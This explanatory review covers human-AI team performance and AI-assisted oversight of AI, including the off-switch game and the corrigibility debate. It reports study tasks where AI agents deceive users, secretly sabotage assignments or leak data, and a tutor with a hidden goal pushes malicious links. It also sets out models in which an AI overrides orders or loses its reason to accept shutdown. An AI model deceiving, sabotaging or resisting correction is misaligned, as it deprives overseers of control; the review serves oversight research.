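The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results. But the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that people do well, such as having an idea, with routine parts that a machine can fill in. When the task is a choice, the person and the AI usually each do the whole task.

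The largest difference depended on who was better alone, as in the seven clinical studies. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the team scored 69 per cent. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the team scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A weaker person also has to be more selective about correcting the AI to improve on it at all.

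Comparing a team with the person or the AI, whichever scored higher alone in the experiment, is slightly unfair to the team, because a lucky score by either one can raise the standard. In over 95 per cent of the results, the person had the final say, so these results are little evidence about other ways of settling disagreements.

These experiments mostly predate general-purpose language models. A later synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only experiments with generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall shrank to −0.20 without the outliers but remained statistically significant.

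Only 171 of the results include a test of the AI alone, so the negative figure comes from a small and perhaps unusual part of the research. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The synthesis also excludes studies that have not passed peer review, so it probably lags behind the latest models.

In 2024, only three experiments had assigned people and AI different parts of a task in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. A newer finding, that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts, is more promising. It is still exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

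### Whether explanations help

In the 2024 synthesis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the team's performance. Explanations might be expected to help people overrule an AI more selectively, because a doctor who can see why the AI made a diagnosis should be able to notice when its reasoning is bad.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) offers one possible reason. Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

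Suppose a person and an AI disagree 40 times, and each is right in 20 of those cases. Without explanations, she accepts half of the AI's answers, regardless of whether they are right. With explanations, she accepts 70 per cent, again regardless of whether they are right. She gains four right answers from the AI and gives up four of her own, so the team's score stays the same. Explanations help only if they are more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

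In the 2026 synthesis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This finding concerns augmentation, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one about complementarity. A person can raise her score just by accepting more answers from a better AI.

Campagner and colleagues suggest using explanations to show how reliable an answer is, for example by marking cases where the AI is uncertain, or to offer alternative answers for the doctor to consider. Such explanations could make her more selective about when to accept the AI's answer, whereas a fluent argument for that answer mainly encourages her to agree.

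### An experiment in which the team did better

Some teams achieve complementarity even when the AI is slightly better than the average person. In a classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people ordered stock for a shop. Orders took time to arrive and sometimes never came. A standard formula recommended how much to order, and a language model could adjust the recommendation and explain why. The table shows average profits as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

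| Who decided on the order | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| The language model, which saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| The language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

For each of the three products in the game, Baek and colleagues took the higher of two scores, the language model's and that of the average person working without it. These higher scores averaged 0.484, and the team's score was about 10 per cent above that. Everyone saw the formula's recommendation, so nobody worked entirely alone. The comparison therefore tests what a person and a language model add to each other when both already have a formula to help them.

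People seem to have improved on the model by noticing things it sometimes missed. The formula kept counting lost orders as if they were still on the way. The model didn't always catch this, but many participants did and ordered more. In summer, they ordered fewer blazers than the model suggested, and as autumn approached, they ordered more than it suggested. The model could also reason about seasons and lost orders, but it and the participants didn't always make the same mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's errors.

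A higher team average does not prove that anyone working with the AI beat both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose half the participants score 40 alone, half score 60, and the AI scores 50. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the team average is 55. That is higher than the 50 that people average alone and the AI scores alone, but each participant has only matched the higher of their own score and the AI's.

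To rule this out, Baek and colleagues compared the spread of scores with and without the AI. Suppose 70 per cent of people would score 50 or less using the better of their own decisions and the AI's, but only 30 per cent of those working with the AI score that low. Then at least 40 per cent must have gained from working with it. By this method, at least 60, 30 and 36 per cent of people gained on the three products. Only the first figure is convincing, because the method uses the largest gap between two groups, and with about 20 people in each, chance can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points. The average individual gain was also statistically significant for only the first product.

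The experiment is still good evidence of complementarity for the group as a whole, because Baek and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned the kinds of help. Ordering stock also differs from most tasks in the earlier syntheses, because the person can choose any quantity instead of one of two answers, and the result of one order gives her information for the next.

### When people lose the skill to correct

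Nearly all these experiments measure a team over a short period and treat the person's ability as fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their estimates cannot show whether people keep their skills. A person can correct the AI only when she knows something it gets wrong. If working with an AI weakens her judgment, the team can lose its advantage even though the AI has not changed.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors became worse at finding adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, after working with AI that helps detect them. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4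 per cent of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, so a lack of basic training is unlikely to explain the drop.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients before and after were different people, and other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, could have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasts or doctors recover once they work without AI again. The result is a good reason to test whether AI causes doctors to lose skill, but it does not prove that it does.

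A modest loss of skill could undo complementarity. Suppose a doctor overrules an AI 50 times and is right in 30 of those cases, so the team gets 10 more answers right than the AI alone. After a year of relying on the AI, she misses 8 of the 30 errors she used to catch and wrongly overrules it 4 more times. She is now right 22 times and wrong 24 times, so the team gets 2 fewer answers right than the AI alone. If the hospital measured the team's performance only at the start, its figures would still show a gain. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about how well complementarity holds up when the AI changes or its users learn.

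Campagner and colleagues recommend making AI assistance take more effort to use, for example by asking doctors for their own answer first, partly to protect their skills. The doctors in all seven of their studies gave their own answer first, but the published counts don't show whether these unaided answers got better or worse over time.

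## Using AI help to check AI output

In the hospital studies, doctors used AI to help judge patients. AI developers rely on people to judge the AI when they train a model, test it and watch for harmful behaviour in use. In RLHF, raters' mistakes can end up in the model. Checking also gets harder as AI systems produce more. A person can check a paragraph in a few minutes but can't read the full record of an AI agent that has run overnight.

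An AI assistant could help the reviewer, which researchers call amplified oversight or scalable oversight. The AI makes up for her limited time and knowledge so that she can correct the AI's mistakes. This fails if the assistant passes those mistakes on to her. Suppose a model writes a program with a security flaw, and the reviewer asks another copy of the model whether the program is safe. The copy overlooks the flaw for the same reason the first one did, and she believes it. Her approval then only repeats the AI's opinion, and training on it rewards the flaw.

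If developers leave all the checking to AI, the checker may share blind spots with the system it checks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, argue that a human-AI team may be harder to fool, because if a model learns to exploit one member's weaknesses, the other may still catch it. They also worry that advanced AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. These are good reasons to keep people involved only if people notice errors that the AI misses, which Jain and colleagues tested in three linked studies.

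### Fact-checking without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, started with 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini models had given to users. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker then checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The most common verdict counted as its answer, and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict counted as its confidence.

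The AI got 87.7 per cent of the sentences right, while a majority vote among five or six people got 80.6 per cent right. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI scored 60.5 per cent and people scored 71.3 per cent. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised the overall score to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the true gain may be a little smaller.

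They then gave people AI help with the 280 difficult sentences. This is a hard test because the assistant is less accurate on these sentences than the people it is helping. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, got either no help or one of nine kinds of help. The table shows the results for seven groups. "No clear change" means the difference from no help could be due to chance.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
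|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse |
| The same, with the AI's confidence as well | 84% | worse |
| Only the verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

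People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much, even though the screen warned that the information could be misleading. They did very well when the AI was right but worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so they had no significant gain overall. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm, so the problem seems to come from showing a verdict along with support for it.

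Search results and quotes were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. (The table's two unaided figures imply an average of about 67 per cent, so the gain may be closer to six points than four.) Quotes can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose the sentence says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI finds a web page saying that builders finished the bridge in 1932 and opened it the next spring. The AI calls the sentence accurate because the year matches. People have a good chance of spotting the mistake if they read only the quote, but they may not look that closely if they have just read a confident explanation.

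In a further round, 264 people received the quotes, and their majority vote was right on 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's answers on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent, achieving complementarity by a clear margin. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

Help that works for beginners can hold back the same people a few months later, once they have had practice. In a later round, unaided people scored 82.7 per cent individually on the full set, up from 75.1 at the start. The quotes no longer helped them significantly, and they did worse with the full display, including verdict and confidence, than with no help.

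### Other kinds of task

Fact-checking suits this approach because people can look things up. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and included long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them.

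The researchers dropped one source that was too easy for the AI and used some of the remaining questions to set their routing rules, which left 952 for the test. The AI scored 68.9 per cent, a majority vote of people 49.9, and the best router 69.3. The router's gain of 0.4 points over the AI is about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether the gain was real.

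Even a perfect router could have scored only about nine points above the AI, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 per cent of the questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so a router that relied on it could not find the cases where people would do better.

People and the AI checker noticed different problems. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor had a hidden goal. People caught the tutor coaxing users into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI checker was better at catching suspicious links. There were few such cases, but the split was almost complete.

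Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI was least confident. In the simpler one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61 per cent of the time.

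The other method, subtask delegation, splits a question into smaller ones. The AI answers those it is confident about, leaves the rest to the person, and combines the answers into a final one. For example, a question might ask which politician joined a certain council in the year that two other events happened. The AI can turn each event into a separate question, and the person can look up the dates the AI is unsure of. On 20 such fact-finding questions, the method got 55 per cent right, only two questions more than people alone, who got 45 per cent. The AI alone got 30 per cent.

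Subtask delegation got all 17 questions about deception wrong. Guessing yes or no would have got about half of them right, so the method wasn't addressing the questions it was given at all. In one conversation, the AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which was the only thing the researchers wanted to know.

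### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) focused on tasks that resemble overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its assignment. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets, and 416 people gave 35,613 answers. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the most common of their answers was used as the result.

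Without help, people scored 62.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3, a gap of 2.8 points compared with 19 in the earlier study. Out of every 100 questions, both were right on about 50, only Sonnet on 15.5, only people on 12.7, and neither on 22. A perfect router, which always chooses the right answer if either has it, would therefore have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent. People also complemented Sonnet better than Gemini 3 Flash did. On the questions kept for testing, a perfect router would have scored 79.1 per cent with Sonnet and people and 74.9 per cent with Sonnet and Gemini, even though people scored slightly lower than Gemini.

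Shi and colleagues tried improved versions of both kinds of help. Sonnet supplied up to three ranked candidate answers with a short reason for each. The researchers showed these in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people would not simply take the top one. For subtask delegation they used Gemini, which now also had to explain how each subtask related to the original question. Gemini answered each subtask several times and based its confidence on how much the answers agreed. It could also split unresolved subtasks again. People reviewed the final answer.

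The table separates the questions the model answered correctly by itself from those it got wrong.

| Kind of help | Questions | People alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |

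The overall scores barely moved, but people lost around 40 per cent of the corrections they would have made without help. The average hides this because it counts both groups of questions together. For Sonnet,

overall accuracy = 0.653 × accuracy where Sonnet is right + 0.347 × accuracy where Sonnet is wrong

Sonnet is right on almost twice as many questions as it is wrong, so a gain of 8 points on the questions it gets right nearly makes up for a loss of 16 points on the others. But the loss matters more for someone checking the AI, because she can only improve on Sonnet's answer when it is wrong. With candidate answers, the share of questions that only people got right fell from 12.7 to about 7.1 per cent, so the oracle ceiling fell from 78.0 to about 72.4 per cent.

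With subtask delegation, people's average accuracy rose by two points. A company that measured only its raters' accuracy would conclude that the tool worked and not notice that the raters were catching fewer of the model's errors.

Showing alternatives did little to prevent this. On some questions, Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but the right answer was also on the list. Of the people who picked a listed answer to these questions, only 11 per cent chose the right one on the lie-detection task and 16 per cent on a task about choosing the better of two replies. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, because each question had two possible answers. People didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so it must be that Sonnet gave more convincing reasons for the wrong answer or that the questions misled people and Sonnet in the same way.

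In one conversation, a user asked how their demographic affected the risk of an eating disorder, and the AI chose "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI replied that it had no information about it. All three unaided people correctly called this reply deceptive. Sonnet's main candidate was that the reply was truthful, and its alternative was that the reply was deceptive. Two of the three people who saw these candidates accepted the wrong one, and at least one of the three answered within nine seconds.

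Subtask delegation was meant to give people the parts of a question the AI was unsure of, but often there were none. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left nothing blank, so people were mostly reviewing a chain of answers that already led to a conclusion. On one question about which of two replies was better, Gemini's answers all favoured the second reply, and all three people who saw them chose it, although three unaided people had chosen the first. Readers can mistake such a chain for careful deliberation when it only restates the model's preference in several steps.

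### How much weight the result can bear

The comparison between helped and unhelped people is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment. The groups may therefore have differed in skill or care. The drop is large, though, and it appeared with both methods. It was still 12.6 points for candidate answers and 10.8 for subtasks when the researchers scored people individually and counted every dataset equally.

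Another problem is that the assistants could not search the web, whereas the models tested alone could on two of the datasets. On one of these, a fact-finding task, candidate answers cut people's accuracy by 26 points, probably in part because those answers were poor. But people with help also did worse on tasks that needed no search. When a household robot's instructions were unsafe, unaided people spotted the danger 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for people with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent for those with subtasks.

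Some of the AI answers counted as errors may have been correct, which makes the exact figures less certain. When raters judged which of two replies was better, the correct answer was whichever one the original user had preferred, but raters did not see the earlier conversation that might have explained the preference. In one sabotage case, raters were marked wrong for agreeing with the AI that an agent was suspicious, but when the researchers read the record, they found that the agent had leaked data.

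The participants were paid online workers with some experience of rating AI, so the results may not apply to security engineers or doctors. Xu and colleagues give the same warning about their own study. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were well behind the strongest models by the time the paper appeared in October 2026. A stronger model would leave people fewer errors to catch.

The researchers also chose difficult questions. They kept only tasks on which a test model scored below 70 per cent, because they needed errors in order to measure corrections. People and AI would both do better on ordinary work, so the gap between 65.3 and 78.0 per cent is weak evidence of how much a perfect router would add there.

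### Why routing did not find the AI's errors

Unaided people were right about many questions that Sonnet got wrong, so a router could have raised accuracy by picking out those questions. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. For each one, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favours the router. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Routing between unaided people and Sonnet did slightly better. Across all the test questions, the best rule scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 67.0 for Sonnet alone and 79.1 for a perfect router.

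A router needs the AI to be less confident when it is wrong. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Agreement among the three people, used as their confidence, scored 0.64.

Adjusting the confidence figures to match the AI's average accuracy doesn't solve this. A model that is right 65 per cent of the time and reports 65 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that figure to pick out the answers more likely to be wrong.

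In many cases where Sonnet would have let the household robot follow an unsafe instruction, it also gave the same answer all five times the researchers asked. A rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer and lost 39 corrections that people would have made. These errors perhaps matter most for safety, because the AI gives no sign that anyone should check them.

An AI's uncertainty is not always a good reason to ask a person. When Sonnet gave split answers across five tries at a cultural question and a person disagreed with it, the person was right 33 times and Sonnet 17. On reasoning puzzles, the person was right only 11 times and Sonnet 17. This is why Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule also accounts for the person's accuracy.

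The researchers also tried routing questions by what they were about. They turned the patterns from Xu and colleagues' study into written rules, for example that people are better at spotting emotional manipulation, and had a language model apply them. The results were about one point worse than leaving everything to the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns found in one set of tasks do not seem to have carried over to the next. Methods that read the internal activity of a smaller model, or trained it to predict its own errors, helped on some datasets but not consistently.

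Routing could not undo the harm from the candidate answers, because both of the router's options are wrong once the person has adopted the AI's mistake. On questions Sonnet got wrong, a system that routed between Sonnet and people who had seen its candidates was 7.2 points less accurate than one that used unaided people.

### When critiques, debate and evidence have helped

Some results are better than these. In the clearest recent example, Jain and colleagues found that search results and quotes improved people's answers when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong.

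AI critics have also helped people to a limited extent. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out mistakes in code. People who used its critiques did better than people working alone. They did not find more bugs than the critic found by itself, but they reported fewer bugs that weren't there, an advantage that a count of the bugs found would miss.

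In a debate, two AI systems or two people argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate between language models, compared with 60 per cent without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports that with human debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In both experiments, the debaters had read a long story that the judge had not, and could show the judge exact quotes from it.

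Debate helped less in other studies. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people who saw two opposing arguments did no better than people with no help. The model had no training in arguing for both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have stopped reading. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment, found that written arguments for two opposing answers didn't improve people's accuracy, but selected extracts from the text did.

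In each successful case, the AI or the human debater gave people material they did not already have and could check for themselves, such as a quote from a web page or a passage from a story. In Shi and colleagues' study, people mostly already had the whole conversation or plan, and the assistant added its opinion about it. An opinion is quicker to accept than to check, and if the AI has misread the conversation, its explanation will probably contain the same misreading. This would also explain why subtask delegation did better on questions that people could answer by looking up separate facts.

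No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The successful studies used different tasks and people from the unsuccessful ones, and nobody has tried evidence without a verdict on the deception tasks. Shi and colleagues recommend trying this, particularly where the AI is confidently wrong. It is less clear what the AI could offer as evidence when everything is already in the transcript. Xu and colleagues suggest highlighting suspicious passages and leaving the person to judge them in context. But highlights also show the person where the AI thinks the problem is, and they may lead the person to pay less attention to unmarked passages.

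## Who should have the last word

A person who overrules an AI may be wrong. Outside simulations like those of Çelikok and colleagues, nobody knows in advance whose model is right, so people need a way to settle disagreements without knowing this.

### Why an AI might accept a veto

An AI that aims to help someone can have a reason to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person it serves. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the AI off.

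Suppose the action is worth 10 points to her with probability 0.6 and −10 points with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0.

- If the AI acts at once, it earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- If it waits for someone who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, which earns 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- If it waits for someone who errs at rate e on both kinds of action, it earns 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

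Waiting is therefore better as long as e is below 0.4. More generally, if the AI believes the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, waiting is better when e is below 1 − p. As in the best rule for deferral, the AI should wait if she is less likely to make a mistake than it would be by going ahead.

Her veto helps the AI only because it carries information. If random chance triggered the switch half the time, e would be 0.5, and waiting would earn 1 point instead of 2.

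Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the AI's other options, however confident the AI is. But an AI that is certain what an action is worth gains nothing by waiting, and it does worse by waiting if she might make a mistake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

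Making an AI easier to stop by giving it more doubt than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.95, the designer sets the AI's estimate at 0.6, and the person errs 20 per cent of the time. The AI waits for the person's decision and earns 7.5 points on average, when acting would have earned 9.

The AI's reason to wait also weakens as it learns. At p = 0.6 it should wait for anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but at p = 0.99 only for someone who errs less than 1 per cent. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where much of the work on the off-switch game comes from, favours AI systems that are uncertain about people's wishes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that an AI which has learned all it can about those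 wishes has no further reason to defer to people. One answer is that someone may still know a fact the AI lacks, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, but this keeps the AI waiting only if it realises that it may be missing something.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to the game can remove the AI's reason to defer. The original game has a single round, a rational person and feedback that takes no effort. In the example above, if asking the person takes 1 point of effort, waiting is worthwhile only when she errs less than 30 per cent of the time.

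### Obeying orders or inferring goals

In the off-switch game, the person can only allow an action or stop it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which she gives an order at each step, and the robot may follow or ignore it. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate how much she cares about each feature of the options, such as speed or price.

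They proved that if the robot's model of her is right, acting on its best estimate of what she wants earns at least as much on average as always obeying, and more if she ever makes mistakes. All of this gain comes from disobeying, because an obedient robot repeats her mistakes. In simulations, the robot mostly obeyed at first and disobeyed more as it learned. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from this, but they waited longer because their orders were less reliable evidence of what they wanted.

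A robot can do harm if its model of a person leaves out something she cares about. Suppose a passenger gets carsick, but the car's software considers only time and tolls. The direct road takes 20 minutes and has a 2-dollar toll. A smoother road takes 25 minutes and has a 3-dollar toll. When she orders the smoother road, her choice saves neither time nor money, so the software treats the order as a mistake and takes the direct road.

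In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a fully obedient robot. Giving a robot too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot always obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model fails too often, the robot keeps obeying. This test would flag the carsick passenger's order, but it would miss the problem if the smoother road were slower but cheaper, because the software would infer that she wants to save money. It might then send her down a winding road to avoid a toll.

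They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI doesn't. The AI has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. The table shows what they earn if the code runs.

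| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| The computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0. If the AI always asks her first, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best choice is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 point on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. They then average (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point over the four cases.

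The person and the AI do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. She can then infer from a question that the code is for version 2.0, so she agrees only if her computer runs that version. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 points. An AI can therefore get better results by sometimes acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

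But the AI does this only because it can't describe the code to her. If it could, she would make the right choice every time and they would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2 points. Garber and colleagues proved that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can decide alone at no loss, even if neither knows the full situation.

Sharing a little more information can shift decisions from the person to the AI. In a variant with three versions, if the person knows only the first digit of her version number, the AI always asks before running code. If she knows the full number, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking. In another example, letting the AI send one extra message turns an AI that always waits into one that hardly ever does. If the pair coordinate perfectly, the extra information never lowers their score. But the score may leave out something she cares about,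 such as being asked before the AI runs anything on her computer.

### When the AI is wrong about the person

In all of these models, the AI decides how far to trust the person, and it relies on an estimate that may be the error she needs to correct. Suppose the AI puts the chance that an action is good at 0.95 and correctly assumes that she errs 10 per cent of the time. It calculates that acting earns 9 points on average and waiting earns 8.5, so it acts. If the true chance is only 0.6, acting earns 2 points on average, and waiting would have earned 5. Overconfidence makes her veto more valuable but also makes the AI less likely to wait for it.

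Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which a programmer's error about what people might want removes the AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer that obedience depend on something easier to check, such as one small module working correctly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being over whether the AI's deference out of uncertainty is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey does.

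*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later set out conditions under which an AI of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows everything the person has observed. The second fails whenever a driver has seen a flood that the car hasn't detected.

A designer can also require the AI to wait regardless of what it calculates. In the example, this rule loses 0.5 points if the AI's confidence is justified and gains 3 if the true chance is 0.6. It therefore raises the average score if the true chance is 0.6 in more than one case in seven. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −10, waiting would be better in both cases. The AI's estimate of 0.95 should already allow for its own faults, but a faulty AI may have failed to include them, so the designer needs evidence from outside the AI, such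 as its record in tests.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi goes further and makes deference a goal in its own right. The AI has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of deference. He proves that such an AI accepts correction in versions of the off-switch game, though developers would still have to train a real system to have these goals. Developers could also reward deference directly in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that this might make deference a stable trait.

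An AI that accepts every correction will accept bad ones too. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses the complaint that an AI is easy to make evil if it doesn't resist. The essay still defends letting people change an AI's values, since the alternative is an AI that protects whatever values it happens to have. The complaint does show that "people should have the last word" is incomplete, because someone has to decide which people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances. It also allows an AI to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

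### Leaving facts to the AI and goals to people

Who has the last word could depend on what the disagreement is about. The AI would correct people's facts and plans, and people would correct the AI's goals. Licklider proposed a similar division, in which people set the goals and machines did the calculation. The off-switch game also fits this division, because the person knows what she wants and the AI has to learn it.

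This works when people can separate their goals from their beliefs about how to reach them. The passenger who ignores the radio wants to reach the hospital quickly, so the software can show her the station's record without questioning her goal. If she would rather avoid a bumpy road, she can tell the software, and there are no grounds for overriding her.

But people often know facts that an AI lacks. An AI with sole authority over facts would have ignored the participants who noticed lost orders in the stock-ordering experiment.

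People also misjudge their own goals. Someone may take a better-paid job and discover that she cared more about free evenings. An AI with records of thousands of similar choices might have predicted this better than she could. It should tell her what it predicts, but a good prediction about most people doesn't give it the right to decide for her, especially since she may be different.

Temptation doesn't fit either category. When a person is tempted to stop at a doughnut shop, the division of labour can't determine whether the AI should correct the person or the person should correct the AI, because someone must first decide whether stopping is a mistake or a preference.

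Facts and values can also mix in a single verdict. Suppose an AI recommends an operation that it correctly expects to succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the patient refuses. Count success as a gain of 1 for her and failure as a loss of w. The operation is worth having if 0.9 is greater than 0.1w, that is, if w is below 9. Her refusal has at least two possible explanations:

- She minds failure 12 times as much as she values success, so refusing is right for her.
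- She minds it only 3 times as much but thinks the operation succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If she knew the true rate, she would accept.

An AI that treats every refusal as a statement of goals leaves the second patient with a false belief, while one that treats every refusal as a factual mistake pressures the first patient to change her values. To tell these cases apart, the AI could ask a patient who refuses how likely she thinks success is before it responds. It is therefore better to divide authority over the parts of a decision, such as the chance of success and how bad a failure would be, than to give the whole decision to either the patient or the AI. This takes longer, though, and some people can't say how much they would mind a failure.

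### Three ways to allocate the last word

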